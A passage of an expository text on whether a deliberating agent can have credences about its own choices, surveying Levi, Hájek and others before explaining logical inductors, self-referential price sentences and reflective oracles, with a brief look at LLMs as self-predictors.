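With the ticket, b is better than a by 2, so she will do b and get 12 − p. Without it, she will do a and get 10, so she should buy the ticket at any price below 2. By Ramsey's method, a price of 2 for a prize of 3 means a credence of about 0.67 that she will do b. But she was going to do a, and only the ticket gave her a reason to do b.

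The implied credence also changes with the size of the prize. She would pay up to 29 for a prize of 30, which gives 0.97, and up to 0.5 for a prize of 1.5, which gives 0.33. Her selling price is different again. Selling the ticket commits her to paying out 3 if she does b, which she wasn't going to do anyway, so she would sell it for any positive sum. Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, is that her price depends on what she stands to gain, so no single betting rate could be her credence.

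The example assumes that she will do whatever is best once she holds the ticket, but she may doubt this. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that she would then do b, and thinks that otherwise she would do a. Holding the ticket is worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 11.6, less the price, so she should pay at most 1.6. This price reflects her credence that she would do b if she had the ticket, not how likely she thinks b is as things stand.

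None of this depends on limited computation. The person in the original example sees at once which option is best, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power would name the same prices.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a ticket on the better option instead. The ticket costs p and pays 3 if she does a. Buying it and doing a leaves her with 13 − p, so she loses nothing at any price up to 3. Her fair price is the whole prize, and her betting rate is 1. If betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will do a. But Levi holds that an option is not open to a person who is certain she won't take it, so a is the only option open to her, and the rule "choose the best of the open options" excludes nothing. The same would happen in every choice, which he calls "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". He concludes that she should not have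 credences about her options.

### Whether the bet or the credence is at fault

The critics accept much of the betting argument but draw a different conclusion from it. Bets can measure a credence only if offering the bet doesn't affect the event. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. He would be far less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for it, because he can picture himself still awake at five in the morning, panicking. It doesn't follow that he had no credence before anyone offered him the bet. Offering a person a bet on her own choice also affects what she chooses, much as telling Ismael's box a prediction changed what it did. The ticket on b therefore shows that bets are a poor way to measure her credence about her own choice, but she may still have one.

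Rabinowicz describes a bet that would interfere less. The person agrees to trade a ticket on b at a fixed price, without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. Buying would give her a reason to do b, and selling would give her a reason not to. Since she doesn't know which she will have to do, the agreement doesn't push her either way. Suppose her credence in b is 0.1 and the ticket pays 3, so that it is worth 0.3 to her. At a price of 0.5 she expects to lose 0.2 if she has to buy, and at a price of 0.1 she expects to lose 0.2 if she has to sell. She expects to lose nothing in either case only if the price is 0.3. If she judges the agreement by its worse side, we can work out her credence from the one price she will accept. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what others will ask of them. He also notes that under Levi's own rule for such decisions, she would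 refuse even at 0.3.

He objects to Levi's ticket on a because a combination can be worth choosing even when one of its parts is not. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. In the same way, someone with any doubt about doing a would be foolish to pay 3 for a ticket that pays 3 at most. Levi answers that the person is choosing the ticket and the act together, which rules out such a doubt. If she considers the ticket by itself, she is treating her act as outside her control and is no longer deliberating about it.

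The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Levi says that a deliberating person could not use credences about her options to calculate expected values, and that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon", but he doesn't say that she would contradict herself by having them. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that many of these disagreements are about words. If a credence is by definition something that shows up in a person's bets, she has none about her present choice. But we could easily define the word more widely. For example, her phone could keep a running estimate of what she will do next, and we could count its figures as her credences wherever she has none of her own. The betting argument therefore settles little by itself, and Spohn's claim that these credences have no use matters more.

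### What such a credence could do

Suppose in the afternoon a diner has a credence of 0.5 that she will drink red wine tonight. At seven she starts to deliberate. On Levi's view, her credence should vanish and may return once she has decided. Hájek objects that people should change their credences in response to evidence, and that she has received none merely by starting to think about the wine.

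Giving up credences about one's options also means giving up others. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, which would worry his wife. Say he thinks she will worry with probability 0.9 if he chooses Iraq and 0.2 if he chooses Italy. If he also has a credence of 0.34 that she will worry, then his credence x that he will choose Iraq must satisfy

0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.34,

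so x is 0.2. To avoid having a credence about his own choice, he must avoid having one about his wife's worry too. Spohn and Levi accept this consequence, but it is a high price for excluding something they consider merely useless.

James Joyce, another critic of Levi, agrees with Spohn that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he sees no need to ban the credences to prevent it. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, he says that the credences "wash out" of the calculation, because an act's expected utility does not depend on how likely the act is. (Someone who enjoys defying predictions is an exception, since a forecast of his own behaviour gives him a reason to do something else.) In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce adds that a person's beliefs about her immediate acts are closely tied to the causes of those acts.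 She can therefore create evidence about what she will do that outweighs any earlier correlations, and is free to believe what she wants about what she will do.

Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price think this is nearly Levi's view in different words. In her reply to Hájek, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova likewise describes the view he attacks as a claim about evidence. She objects that he never considers its most plausible version.

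Credences about one's options can still matter indirectly, as in the Death in Damascus problem. A woman has to spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he expects her to choose. Suppose he is right nine times in ten and her credence that she will go to Aleppo is 0.7. The probability that he is in Aleppo is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, so she has reason to choose Damascus. But if she then leans towards Damascus, he is more likely to be there, and she has reason to choose Aleppo. The two cities look equally safe only when her credence is 0.5. Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius have built theories of deliberation on this kind of process, in which a person keeps revising her credences about her options until they settle. Rabinowicz reports Spohn's reply that decision theory was never meant to describe the process of deliberating.

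A reasoner with unlimited computing power would face the same loop in Damascus, though she could find the resting point without approaching it step by step. Rabinowicz suggests another use that does depend on limited computation. If an option looks unattractive and a person thinks she is unlikely to take it, she can save time by thinking about it less.

### Certain to choose well, but not yet certain what to choose

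Levi's argument about the open options also depends on how fast the person can think. He argues that if she is certain she will choose rationally, only the rational options are open to her. Hájek replies that she may first have to work out which options those are. Someone with two job offers may be certain that she will take the better one and still need a week to find out which it is, and both offers remain open to her until she does. If she already has all the relevant facts, her uncertainty about which offer is better is logical uncertainty.

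Levi could say that he means an ideally rational person, who sees the best option immediately. But such a person doesn't deliberate, and Hájek suggests that the slogan should be "rationality crowds out deliberation". He cites Robert Stalnaker, who wrote that a logically omniscient reasoner has no need to deliberate. So a reasoner who is sure she will choose well can be sure what she will choose only if she has nothing left to work out. Reasoners with limits can have credences about their own acts, as logical inductors do.

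Hájek adds that a rational person need not be certain that she is rational, since her evidence about this is rarely conclusive. More computing power would not remove that doubt, because it concerns what kind of agent she is. But a program that knows its own code could, with enough computation, work out whether it will choose well.

### Planning around oneself

Even if Levi is right, he excludes only predictions about the choice a person is making now. White points out that predicting later choices is a normal part of managing one's own faults. In an example philosophers often discuss, an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to write a review. Suppose that accepting and writing it is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without ever writing it is worth 0. If the professor thinks he would write it with probability 0.3, accepting has an expected value of only 3. He should decline, even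 though only his own will would stop him from writing the review. In White's example, someone who expects to say something cruel to her mother on the phone should perhaps not make the Mother's Day call.

White doesn't think expected value settles every such case. In one case, Pierre knows that he will probably betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now to impress the popular crowd. White objects that Pierre is using his disloyalty to gain something he would have to give up if he were a better friend. It would be different if Pierre told the secret now to avoid blurting it out later, when it would do more harm.

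The case for planning around procrastination doesn't depend on limited computation either. The professor knows that he ought to write the review, and unlimited computing power would not strengthen his will.

Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026) goes further and argues that a person can be certain what she will choose while she is still choosing. In her view, "Will I do it?" and "Shall I do it?" are separate questions, which people answer with different kinds of reasons. A prediction cannot replace a decision, but it need not prevent one. Suppose a woman's best friend tells her that she will adopt a child, and she trusts her friend completely. She is now certain that she will, but she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. She has no reason to become less certain as she comes to see them that way.

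If this is right, even the weaker version of the thesis is false. Levi would say that the woman no longer has a real alternative. Hieronymi replies that the future can be certain and still depend on the woman's decision. She contrasts this with a genetic condition that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does, where the outcome is uncertain but the patient has nothing to decide.

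The adoption example needs someone who takes time to appreciate her reasons, since a reasoner who fully appreciated them at once would decide immediately. Another of Hieronymi's examples doesn't depend on slow reasoning. A woman pays neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. Shortly before 7:30 she sees the weather and decides to stay on the couch, but she remains confident that the neuroscientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk."

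## A logical inductor that forecasts its own beliefs

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues showed in *Logical Induction* (2016) how to write a program that assigns probabilities to claims about itself. The program, called a logical inductor, gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, where a day is a stage of the calculation. If the language can describe programs, some of its sentences are about the inductor, such as "the inductor will give this sentence a probability above 0.7 tomorrow".

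### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the inductor gives a sentence a probability of 0.75, anyone can buy shares in that sentence from the inductor, or sell them to it, for 75 cents each.

A second program, the deductive process, publishes theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. It is reliable but slow, and the inductor is supposed to reach sensible prices long before the theorems appear.

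The traders are also programs. A trader counts as efficient if the number of steps it takes on day n stays within a limit that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Each day it places an order, which may depend on the prices. For example, one trader compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ", which means the same thing. If φ costs 0.4 and "not not φ" costs 0.6, it buys 0.2 shares of φ and sells 0.2 shares of "not not φ". It pays 8 cents and receives 12, and the two holdings cancel out whether φ is true or false, so it gains 4 cents.

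Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, so winning once is not enough to show that the prices are bad. Suppose the inductor prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem is proved on day 20, the trader has risked at most 10 dollars by then. After 1,000 days it has gained 500 dollars, and its gains can keep growing without limit.

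The exact definition has to value shares that have not paid out yet. It considers every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with elementary logic and the theorems published so far, and values the trader's holdings under each. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. The definition therefore also counts profits on sentences that nobody can ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays 5 dollars for holdings worth at least 10 dollars, because at least one of the sentences is true.

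A logical inductor is any computable sequence of market prices that no efficient trader can exploit, a condition called the logical induction criterion. A trader exploits the market if it makes unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. The criterion is weaker than the Dutch book standard, because a logical inductor may lose money to a bookmaker with more computing power, and even an efficient trader may take some money from it without exploiting it.

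### How the algorithm sets its prices

It is not obvious that any computable prices can meet this criterion, since there are infinitely many efficient traders. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets it by finding prices at which the traders have nothing to gain.

Setting the price is easy with one trader and one sentence. Suppose the trader orders 6 − 10p shares when the price is p, where a negative number means selling. It would buy 2 shares at 0.4 and sell 2 at 0.8. At 0.6 it does nothing, so the algorithm sets the price at 0.6. If a trader would buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price at 1, where the trader pays a dollar for a share that can never be worth more than a dollar. The algorithm sets the price at 0 for a trader that would always sell.

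One of these solutions always exists if the order changes continuously with the price. A trader that buys at a price of 0 and sells at a price of 1 must then do nothing at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result of this kind, guarantees a solution for many sentences at once. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions for suitable prices. The prices it finds may differ slightly from the ideal ones, but they limit the trader's gain to at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, and therefore to at most one dollar in total.

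To deal with all the efficient traders, the algorithm lists them and combines them into one large trader, adding another each day. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could push the trader's losses past that budget. Otherwise, when the orders are added up, one trader's unlimited losses might cancel another's unlimited gains. Since nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader needs to risk, the algorithm runs copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. Traders further down the list, and copies with larger budgets, trade on a smaller scale, which keeps the total possible loss finite.

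If an efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would gain without limit. The other copies could lose only a limited amount, so the combined trader would also gain without limit. But at these prices the combined trader can gain at most one dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

### Predicting programs that take too long to run

Suppose a program takes a number n, runs for an enormous time, and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof shows this for all n. The only way to prove it for a particular n is to run the program. If the deductive process finishes doing so on day 2ⁿ, the result for n = 50 appears after more than 10¹⁵ days.

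The inductor learns to price these sentences accurately long before the deductive process settles them. Its price on day n for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" converges to 1 as n increases. If this price kept falling below 0.9, a trader could buy one share, wait for the deductive process to settle the sentence, collect a dollar and start again. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never risk more than 90 cents, so it would exploit the market.

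Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem provability induction. It holds for any sequence of provable sentences that an efficient program can write down, even if the sentences are very hard to prove. The paper compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

If the program is an agent that always chooses A, the inductor learns to expect A in each new situation without having to simulate the agent or find a short proof about its code. Lloyd's wife predicted his lunch in much the same way. The inductor can also learn to predict choices that vary, provided that some efficient program can generate the correct predictions.

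A related theorem covers agents that choose among several options. If the agent's program outputs exactly one of 0, 1 and 2, the inductor's day-n prices for the three outputs on input n come to add up to about 1, even while it can't predict which output will occur. The inductor can also learn whether programs will reach a decision at all. If an efficient program can generate a list of programs that all stop, the inductor learns in time that they stop. Programs that never stop are harder to predict. If every program on the list runs forever, the inductor learns at least not to expect them to stop within a very long time.

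Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient program can find. Garrabrant and colleagues' example is the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. On the usual definition, Ack(1,1) is 3, Ack(2,2) is 7 and Ack(3,3) is 61, but Ack(4,4) is far too large to write out in decimal. The sentence "digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7" is short, and the inductor has to assign it a probability on day n, long before anyone could calculate the digit.

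The paper calls such a sequence pseudorandom with frequency 0.1 if a tenth of the sentences are true in the long run and the same proportion holds in every infinite selection that an efficient method can make, even a method that uses the inductor's own prices. The inductor's price then converges to 0.1. If the price stayed at 0.15, a trader who sold shares would gain 5 cents per share on average. Nobody has proved that these digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, so the result for π is conditional. By the same theorem, if an agent chooses A in 30 per cent of situations and its choices have no pattern that an efficient program can exploit, the inductor's price for A converges to 0.3.

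A record of past forecasts can mislead even when each forecast was reasonable. In another of the paper's examples, the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit per group determines whether its sentences are all true or all false. The right price for each sentence is 0.5. But if the group of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90 per cent of the first 1,111 sentences were true. If the next group, of 10,000, then turns out false, at most 10 per cent of the first 11,111 were. Someone who judged the inductor by how often its 50 per cent forecasts came true would think it badly calibrated on most days. An agent whose choices over long periods all depend on the same hard calculation would produce a similar record.

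### The sentence "my price today is below 0.5"

The inductor can also price sentences about its own prices. For each day n, let χ(n) be the sentence "the price of χ(n) on day n is below 0.5". The sentence's price that day determines whether it is true, just as an announced prediction determined which light Ismael's contrary box would flash.

If the price of χ(n) on day n is 0.4, the sentence is true. A trader who buys a share for 40 cents receives a dollar once the deductive process has worked out that day's prices, and so gains 60 cents. If the price is 0.6, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share for 60 cents keeps all of it. If the price keeps returning to values such as 0.4 or 0.6, a trader can go on collecting these gains. It limits how much it has at stake in unsettled shares, so its possible losses stay bounded and it exploits the market. The same argument works for any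 fixed distance from 0.5, however small, so in a logical inductor the price of χ(n) on day n must converge to 0.5.

At first, this does not seem to solve the problem. Even at a price of 0.499, the sentence is true and a buyer gains about 50 cents per share. A trader who bought one share whenever the price was below 0.5, and sold one otherwise, could exploit any market, gaining at least 50 cents every day.

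The rules exclude this trader because its order jumps at 0.5. A permitted trader might order 10 × (0.5 − p) shares instead. At a price of 0.4 it buys one share and gains 60 cents, and at 0.49 it buys a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents. Its gains shrink towards zero as the price approaches 0.5, and their total can remain finite. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that a continuous trader in effect sees prices with limited precision, so a small enough change in price makes no difference to what it does.

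Each χ(n) is still either true or false. If the price on some day is 0.4998, that day's sentence is true, and anyone who has calculated the price knows this. The inductor cannot price the sentence near 1, because that would make it false. The paper's calibration results imply that the proportion of true sentences among the χ(n) keeps returning to about one half over time.

We can apply this to predicting behaviour. Suppose an agent calculates the inductor's price for "the agent will choose A today" and chooses A only if the price is below 0.5. The inductor's forecast converges to 0.5. This forecast is stable, unlike a yes-or-no prediction announced to the same agent, but it does not help predict the agent's choice on any particular day.

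### Knowing today's beliefs and trusting later ones

The inductor's prices for most claims about its own prices are much more definite. Suppose that on day n its price for some other sentence φ(n) is 0.73. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for large n, its price for "today's price of φ(n) is between 0.7 and 0.8" is close to 1, and its price for "today's price of φ(n) is between 0.2 and 0.3" is close to 0. A trader could exploit an inductor that kept making mistakes about this, because anyone can check the prices later.

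The result doesn't cover prices too close to the boundary. If today's price of φ(n) is very near 0.73, for example, the result doesn't determine the inductor's price for "today's price of φ(n) is above 0.73". The width of the excluded zone shrinks towards zero as n increases, but the zone never disappears. It can't, because χ(n) is a claim about which side of 0.5 its own price is on, and that price is very close to 0.5. An inductor can therefore be almost certain that the price of χ(n) is between 0.49 and 0.51 without being at all sure which side of 0.5 it is on.

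A logical inductor will have calculated more by a later day, so its price for a sentence may change, but it can't expect that price to rise on average. Suppose its price today for "the program outputs A on input n" is 0.6. It might give a probability of two thirds to a price of 0.9 on day 2ⁿ and one third to a price of 0, for an average of 0.6. If the later price regularly averaged 0.8, a trader could buy today at 0.6, sell later and gain 20 cents a share on average.

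The inductor also defers to its later prices. If it assumes that a sentence's price on day 2ⁿ will be above 0.9, its current probability for that sentence is at least about 0.9. It treats its future self roughly as a person treats a colleague who has the same information and more time to think. This trust applies only to beliefs, so Professor Procrastinate could agree with everything he will believe next month and still expect not to write the review.

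Formal proof allows less self-trust than this. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. An inductor that works from Peano arithmetic can still learn from experience that nobody finds a contradiction. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's price on day n for "no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer" converges to 1. Its price for the claim that arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, does not converge to 1, because the limiting price of any sentence the axioms can't prove is below 1.

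### No deadline and no fast algorithm

All these theorems describe what happens in the long run, and none gives a useful bound on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could ruin all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23, for example by setting them to zero, and it would still be a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of days, so a machine could give absurd prices for its first billion days and still meet the criterion. The criterion alone therefore doesn't guarantee that any forecast somebody actually sees will be good.

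An inductor's early prices can be very strange, because it might not yet have learned how "and" works. In one of the paper's examples, it prices "φ and ψ" at 0.12 on day 17 but ψ at only 0.01. Dividing the first price by the second to get the probability of φ given ψ would produce 12, so the paper's definition caps such results at 1.

The algorithm is also very slow. It is computable, but only given unlimited memory and time, and the paper describes it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A better algorithm could be faster, but the self-referential sentence shows that no logical inductor can be efficient in the sense that the traders are. Suppose an efficient program could compute the price of χ(n) by day n. A trader could run this program, work out whether χ(n) was true, and buy or sell one share accordingly. Its order would not jump with the listed price, because the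 trader would choose it before looking at the list. Since the price is about 0.5, the trader would gain about 50 cents each time and so exploit the market.

A logical inductor must therefore take longer to set its prices than any efficient trader has to run. Lloyd's slower predictor was safe from the reverser for the same reason. So the theorems describe a slow reasoner, not an agent that predicts itself with little computation. The reasoner learns to predict much faster programs, as well as some programs that are slower than it is but follow simple patterns.

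### Whether the criterion asks too much

One might object that the criterion seems absurdly strict for a reasoner with limited computation. Someone who hasn't calculated the nth binary digit of π should assign a probability of one half to that digit being 1. Yet a logical inductor must, in the long run, have the right answer for the nth digit by day n.

The claim about the inductor follows from provability induction, though not by applying it directly to the sentences "digit n is a 1", because about half of them appear to be false. For each n, either "digit n is a 1" or "digit n is a 0" is a theorem. Known methods find the first n binary digits of π in far fewer than n² steps when n is large, so an efficient program can write down the true sentence for each n. Provability induction applies to this list of true sentences, so the inductor's prices for them go to 1.

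The demand is not absurd, because an efficient trader has had enough time to calculate the digit by day n. The inductor has even more time, so it would be odd to let it keep its price at one half. The objection would be serious if the inductor had to predict digits that are out of reach, such as the one in position Ack(n,n), but the criterion doesn't require that. If those digits are pseudorandom, the inductor's price for "the digit is a 1" approaches one half, as the objector thinks it should. The inductor must learn only those computable sequences that an efficient program can generate.

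A weaker but valid complaint is that "efficient" allows a running time of any fixed power of n, so a trader may take n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n. On day 2 that is already more than 10³⁰ steps. The algorithm has to guard against all such traders, including those that no real computer could run, which is part of why it is so slow.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework doesn't depend on this definition of efficiency. Stricter limits on the traders would allow faster inductors that learn less. If the limit admitted only traders with short programs, the inductor would still have to learn the digits of π, because a very short program calculates them. But if the limit were on running time, and traders had too few steps on day n to calculate the nth digit and no other way to predict it, a price of one half could be good enough.

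### Actions as beliefs that come true

A logical inductor makes forecasts but doesn't act, so building an agent from one requires connecting its prices to something that acts. Suppose a machine raises an arm every day on which the inductor's price for "the arm goes up today" is above 0.5. This sentence reverses χ(n), because it is true when its price is above the threshold rather than below it. If its price is 0.9, the arm goes up, and traders who buy gain 10 cents per share, which pushes the price towards 1. If its price is 0.1, the arm stays down, and traders who sell gain 10 cents per share, which pushes the price towards 0.

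The price can settle near 1 or near 0, and in either case the forecast is accurate and traders have almost nothing left to gain. The obedient version of Ismael's box also had two correct predictions. The result may depend on the order in which the algorithm lists its traders, since those near the top trade on a larger scale. The criterion does not favour the outcome that would be better for the agent, so a self-fulfilling belief can lock in a bad choice.

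*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an essay about large language models, uses such beliefs to define actions. It describes a predictor that can form beliefs about its own beliefs and has an actuator, such as a body, that lets its beliefs affect the world. The predictor's actions are, roughly, the beliefs that become more likely to be true when it holds them. In the essay's example, a person has learned that whenever she believes she will pick up a glass of water, she does, so "I pick up the glass" counts as an action. "The sun will rise" is not an action, because the sun rises whether or not she believes it will.

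The essay similarly defines goals as beliefs that the predictor finds probable and that depend on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal of the person with the glass. "I will freeze" also depends on what she does, but it isn't a goal because she doesn't think it likely. This definition excludes ambitions that seem unlikely at first. A child who dreams of an Olympic medal doesn't expect to win one. The essay suggests that such a goal works as a bias, a belief so firm that the child's other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, adjust to fit it.

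The essay acknowledges a more immediate problem with the definition of action. When the person believes that she will be hydrated, she becomes hydrated, so being hydrated, a consequence of her action, also meets the definition. The essay proposes counting only the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that carries all the information the predictor has about its actuator. Once we know she believes she will pick up the glass, her belief about being hydrated adds no information about what her arm will do, so we can leave it out.

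This works for the glass, but other cases are harder. A person who expects to sleep badly may lie awake because of that expectation, yet she doesn't choose to lie awake. The remedy excludes her insomnia only if the insomnia doesn't pass through the actuator, and the essay doesn't specify what the actuator is. In a human, it is hard to identify the actuator without already knowing which bodily events are actions.

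The proposal also removes Hieronymi's distinction between "Will I do it?" and "Shall I do it?", because a predictor whose beliefs move its arm settles the second question by settling the first. Joyce's view of self-made evidence is closer to the proposal, but he still needs a person's preferences to explain which evidence she creates. In the arm example, both forecasts are equally accurate, so the inductor can't decide whether to raise the arm by accuracy alone.

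It is also unclear what choosing is on this account, since the predictor is a deterministic program and its actions are just some of its beliefs. One natural answer is that it chooses as long as it is uncertain where its own reasoning will lead, but then it seems to lose its ability to choose just as it becomes fully rational. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability the inductor assigns to each sentence converges, and as its beliefs settle, its uncertainty about its own reasoning fades.

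This argument needs a qualification, because the convergence theorem is about one fixed sentence over time. The price of "I raise the arm on day 7" does settle, but this is harmless because day 7 is over by then. Choice depends on the price on day n of a sentence about day n, and such prices can stay uncertain for ever. For example, the price of χ(n) is near 0.5 on every late day, and the price of an Ackermann digit is near 0.1. An inductor that faces a new and difficult decision each day may therefore always stay uncertain about its decisions. That uncertainty does disappear if the decisions follow a pattern that an efficient program can generate, because provability induction then applies.

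A better reason to worry is that the inductor knows its current prices. Suppose the machine raises the arm whenever the price of another sentence, such as "it will be warm today", is above 0.7. If that price is 0.9, the inductor is almost certain that the price is above 0.7, and so that the arm will go up. It can be unsure only if the price is very close to 0.7. On earlier days it could not know what this price would be, so it may have been unsure about the arm. So if choice is uncertainty about one's own reasoning, this inductor has a choice while it is still working out the price and loses it once the price is settled. Most people also become sure of what they will do at about the time they make up their minds.

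## Agents that predict themselves with a reflective oracle

A logical inductor assigns a probability near one half to a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below one half, though only in the long run. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, handle such cases exactly and at once, but they assume a device that no computer could fully reproduce. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult to answer a certain kind of question in a single step. A reflective oracle answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle.

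The programs may toss coins, so each has some probability of outputting 1 rather than 0. A question names a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle has to follow three rules:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, and it may choose between them at random with any odds.

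A program can use these questions to measure another program's probabilities. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle answers no for p = 0.5, yes for p = 0.25 and no for p = 0.375. Each answer halves the remaining range, so the program can find the probability to within about 0.001 with ten questions, however long M would take to run.

A slightly weaker version of the rules covers programs that may never stop. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. Between those values it can give either answer, so in effect it can divide the remaining 0.2 probability between the two outputs in any way.

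### The contrary program

Let C be a program with access to its own code. It queries the oracle about whether C outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. This is Lloyd's reverser with the oracle in place of the predictor, and any oracle that always gave the same answer to this query would be wrong about C.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes. C outputs 1 only when the answer is no, which happens with probability 1 − x. If x is less than one half, C outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer yes and x must be 1. If x is more than one half, C outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always answer no and x must be 0. Both cases contradict themselves, so x is 1/2. C then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random. Leike,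 Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that every reflective oracle must answer yes to C's question with probability 1/2.

The probability that the oracle answers yes depends on the question. If C asked whether it would output 1 with probability above 0.7, then output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no, the only consistent oracle would answer yes 30 per cent of the time, and C would output 1 with probability exactly 0.7.

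No prediction of Ismael's contrary box could be correct because the box could only flash red or green, but a probabilistic prediction of C can be correct because C has become a random device. Calculation can determine whether the logical inductor's sentence about its own price is true on a given day, but it cannot determine C's output before the oracle answers, so the remaining uncertainty about C is empirical rather than logical.

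A program that does whatever the oracle predicts has three consistent solutions, because its behaviour will match the prediction whether the oracle answers yes always, never or half the time. Many different reflective oracles therefore exist, and the rules do not select one whose predictions lead to good choices.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Solving for C alone was easy, but a reflective oracle has to give consistent answers to infinitely many questions about programs that may all depend on one another's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that this is possible.

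In a graph of C's case, the horizontal axis is a guess at x, and the vertical axis shows the values of x that the rules would then permit. The graph lies at 1 to the left of one half and at 0 to the right. At exactly one half the oracle may answer at random, so every value from 0 to 1 is permitted and a vertical line joins the two parts. A consistent oracle corresponds to a point where the graph meets the diagonal, because there the guess is itself a permitted value. If the oracle had to give a definite yes or no at one half, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

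Brouwer's theorem, which the logical inductor's algorithm relies on, requires a continuous function, and the oracle's answers are not continuous. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem covers rules that permit a range of results for each guess, provided that the rule permits at least one result for every guess, any mixture of two permitted results is also permitted, and the rule's graph includes its edges. The proof requires Ky Fan's 1952 extension of this theorem to infinitely many dimensions, because it has one dimension for every question and every program.

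Fallenstein and colleagues start from a guess at how often the oracle answers yes to each question and how often each program outputs 1. They then revise the guess by following every program for one step. If a program tosses a fair coin, its new probability is the average of the probabilities for the two states it might move into. If it consults the oracle, the average is weighted by the guessed chance of each answer. These averages change smoothly with the guess. Only the oracle's probabilities of answering yes can jump, and wherever they do, the rules allow any probability from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore applies, so there is a guess that the revision can leave unchanged. That guess describes a reflective oracle, although the proof gives no method for finding it.

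### Choosing and playing with an oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be their expected utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes an auxiliary program that outputs 1 with probability

(1 + u₁ − u₀) / 2.

This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. For example, if action 0 earns 20 dollars with utility 1, and action 1 earns 15 dollars with utility 0.75, the auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers no, and the agent takes the 20 dollars. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random.

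The method still works when the world contains other agents of the same kind. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player tried to predict the other by running the other's program, both would run forever, since each program would start by simulating the other.

The first player in effect asks the oracle whether the second plays heads with probability above one half, and plays heads if so. The second asks whether the first plays heads with probability below one half, and plays heads if so. If the second player favoured heads, the first would always play heads, so the second would always play tails, a contradiction. Assuming that the second favours tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. The only consistent solution is that both play heads with probability one half.

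This is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium whenever their oracle is reflective, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. The players here are ordinary programs in the world and get their randomness from the oracle, whereas game theory usually lists the players separately and assumes they can randomise.

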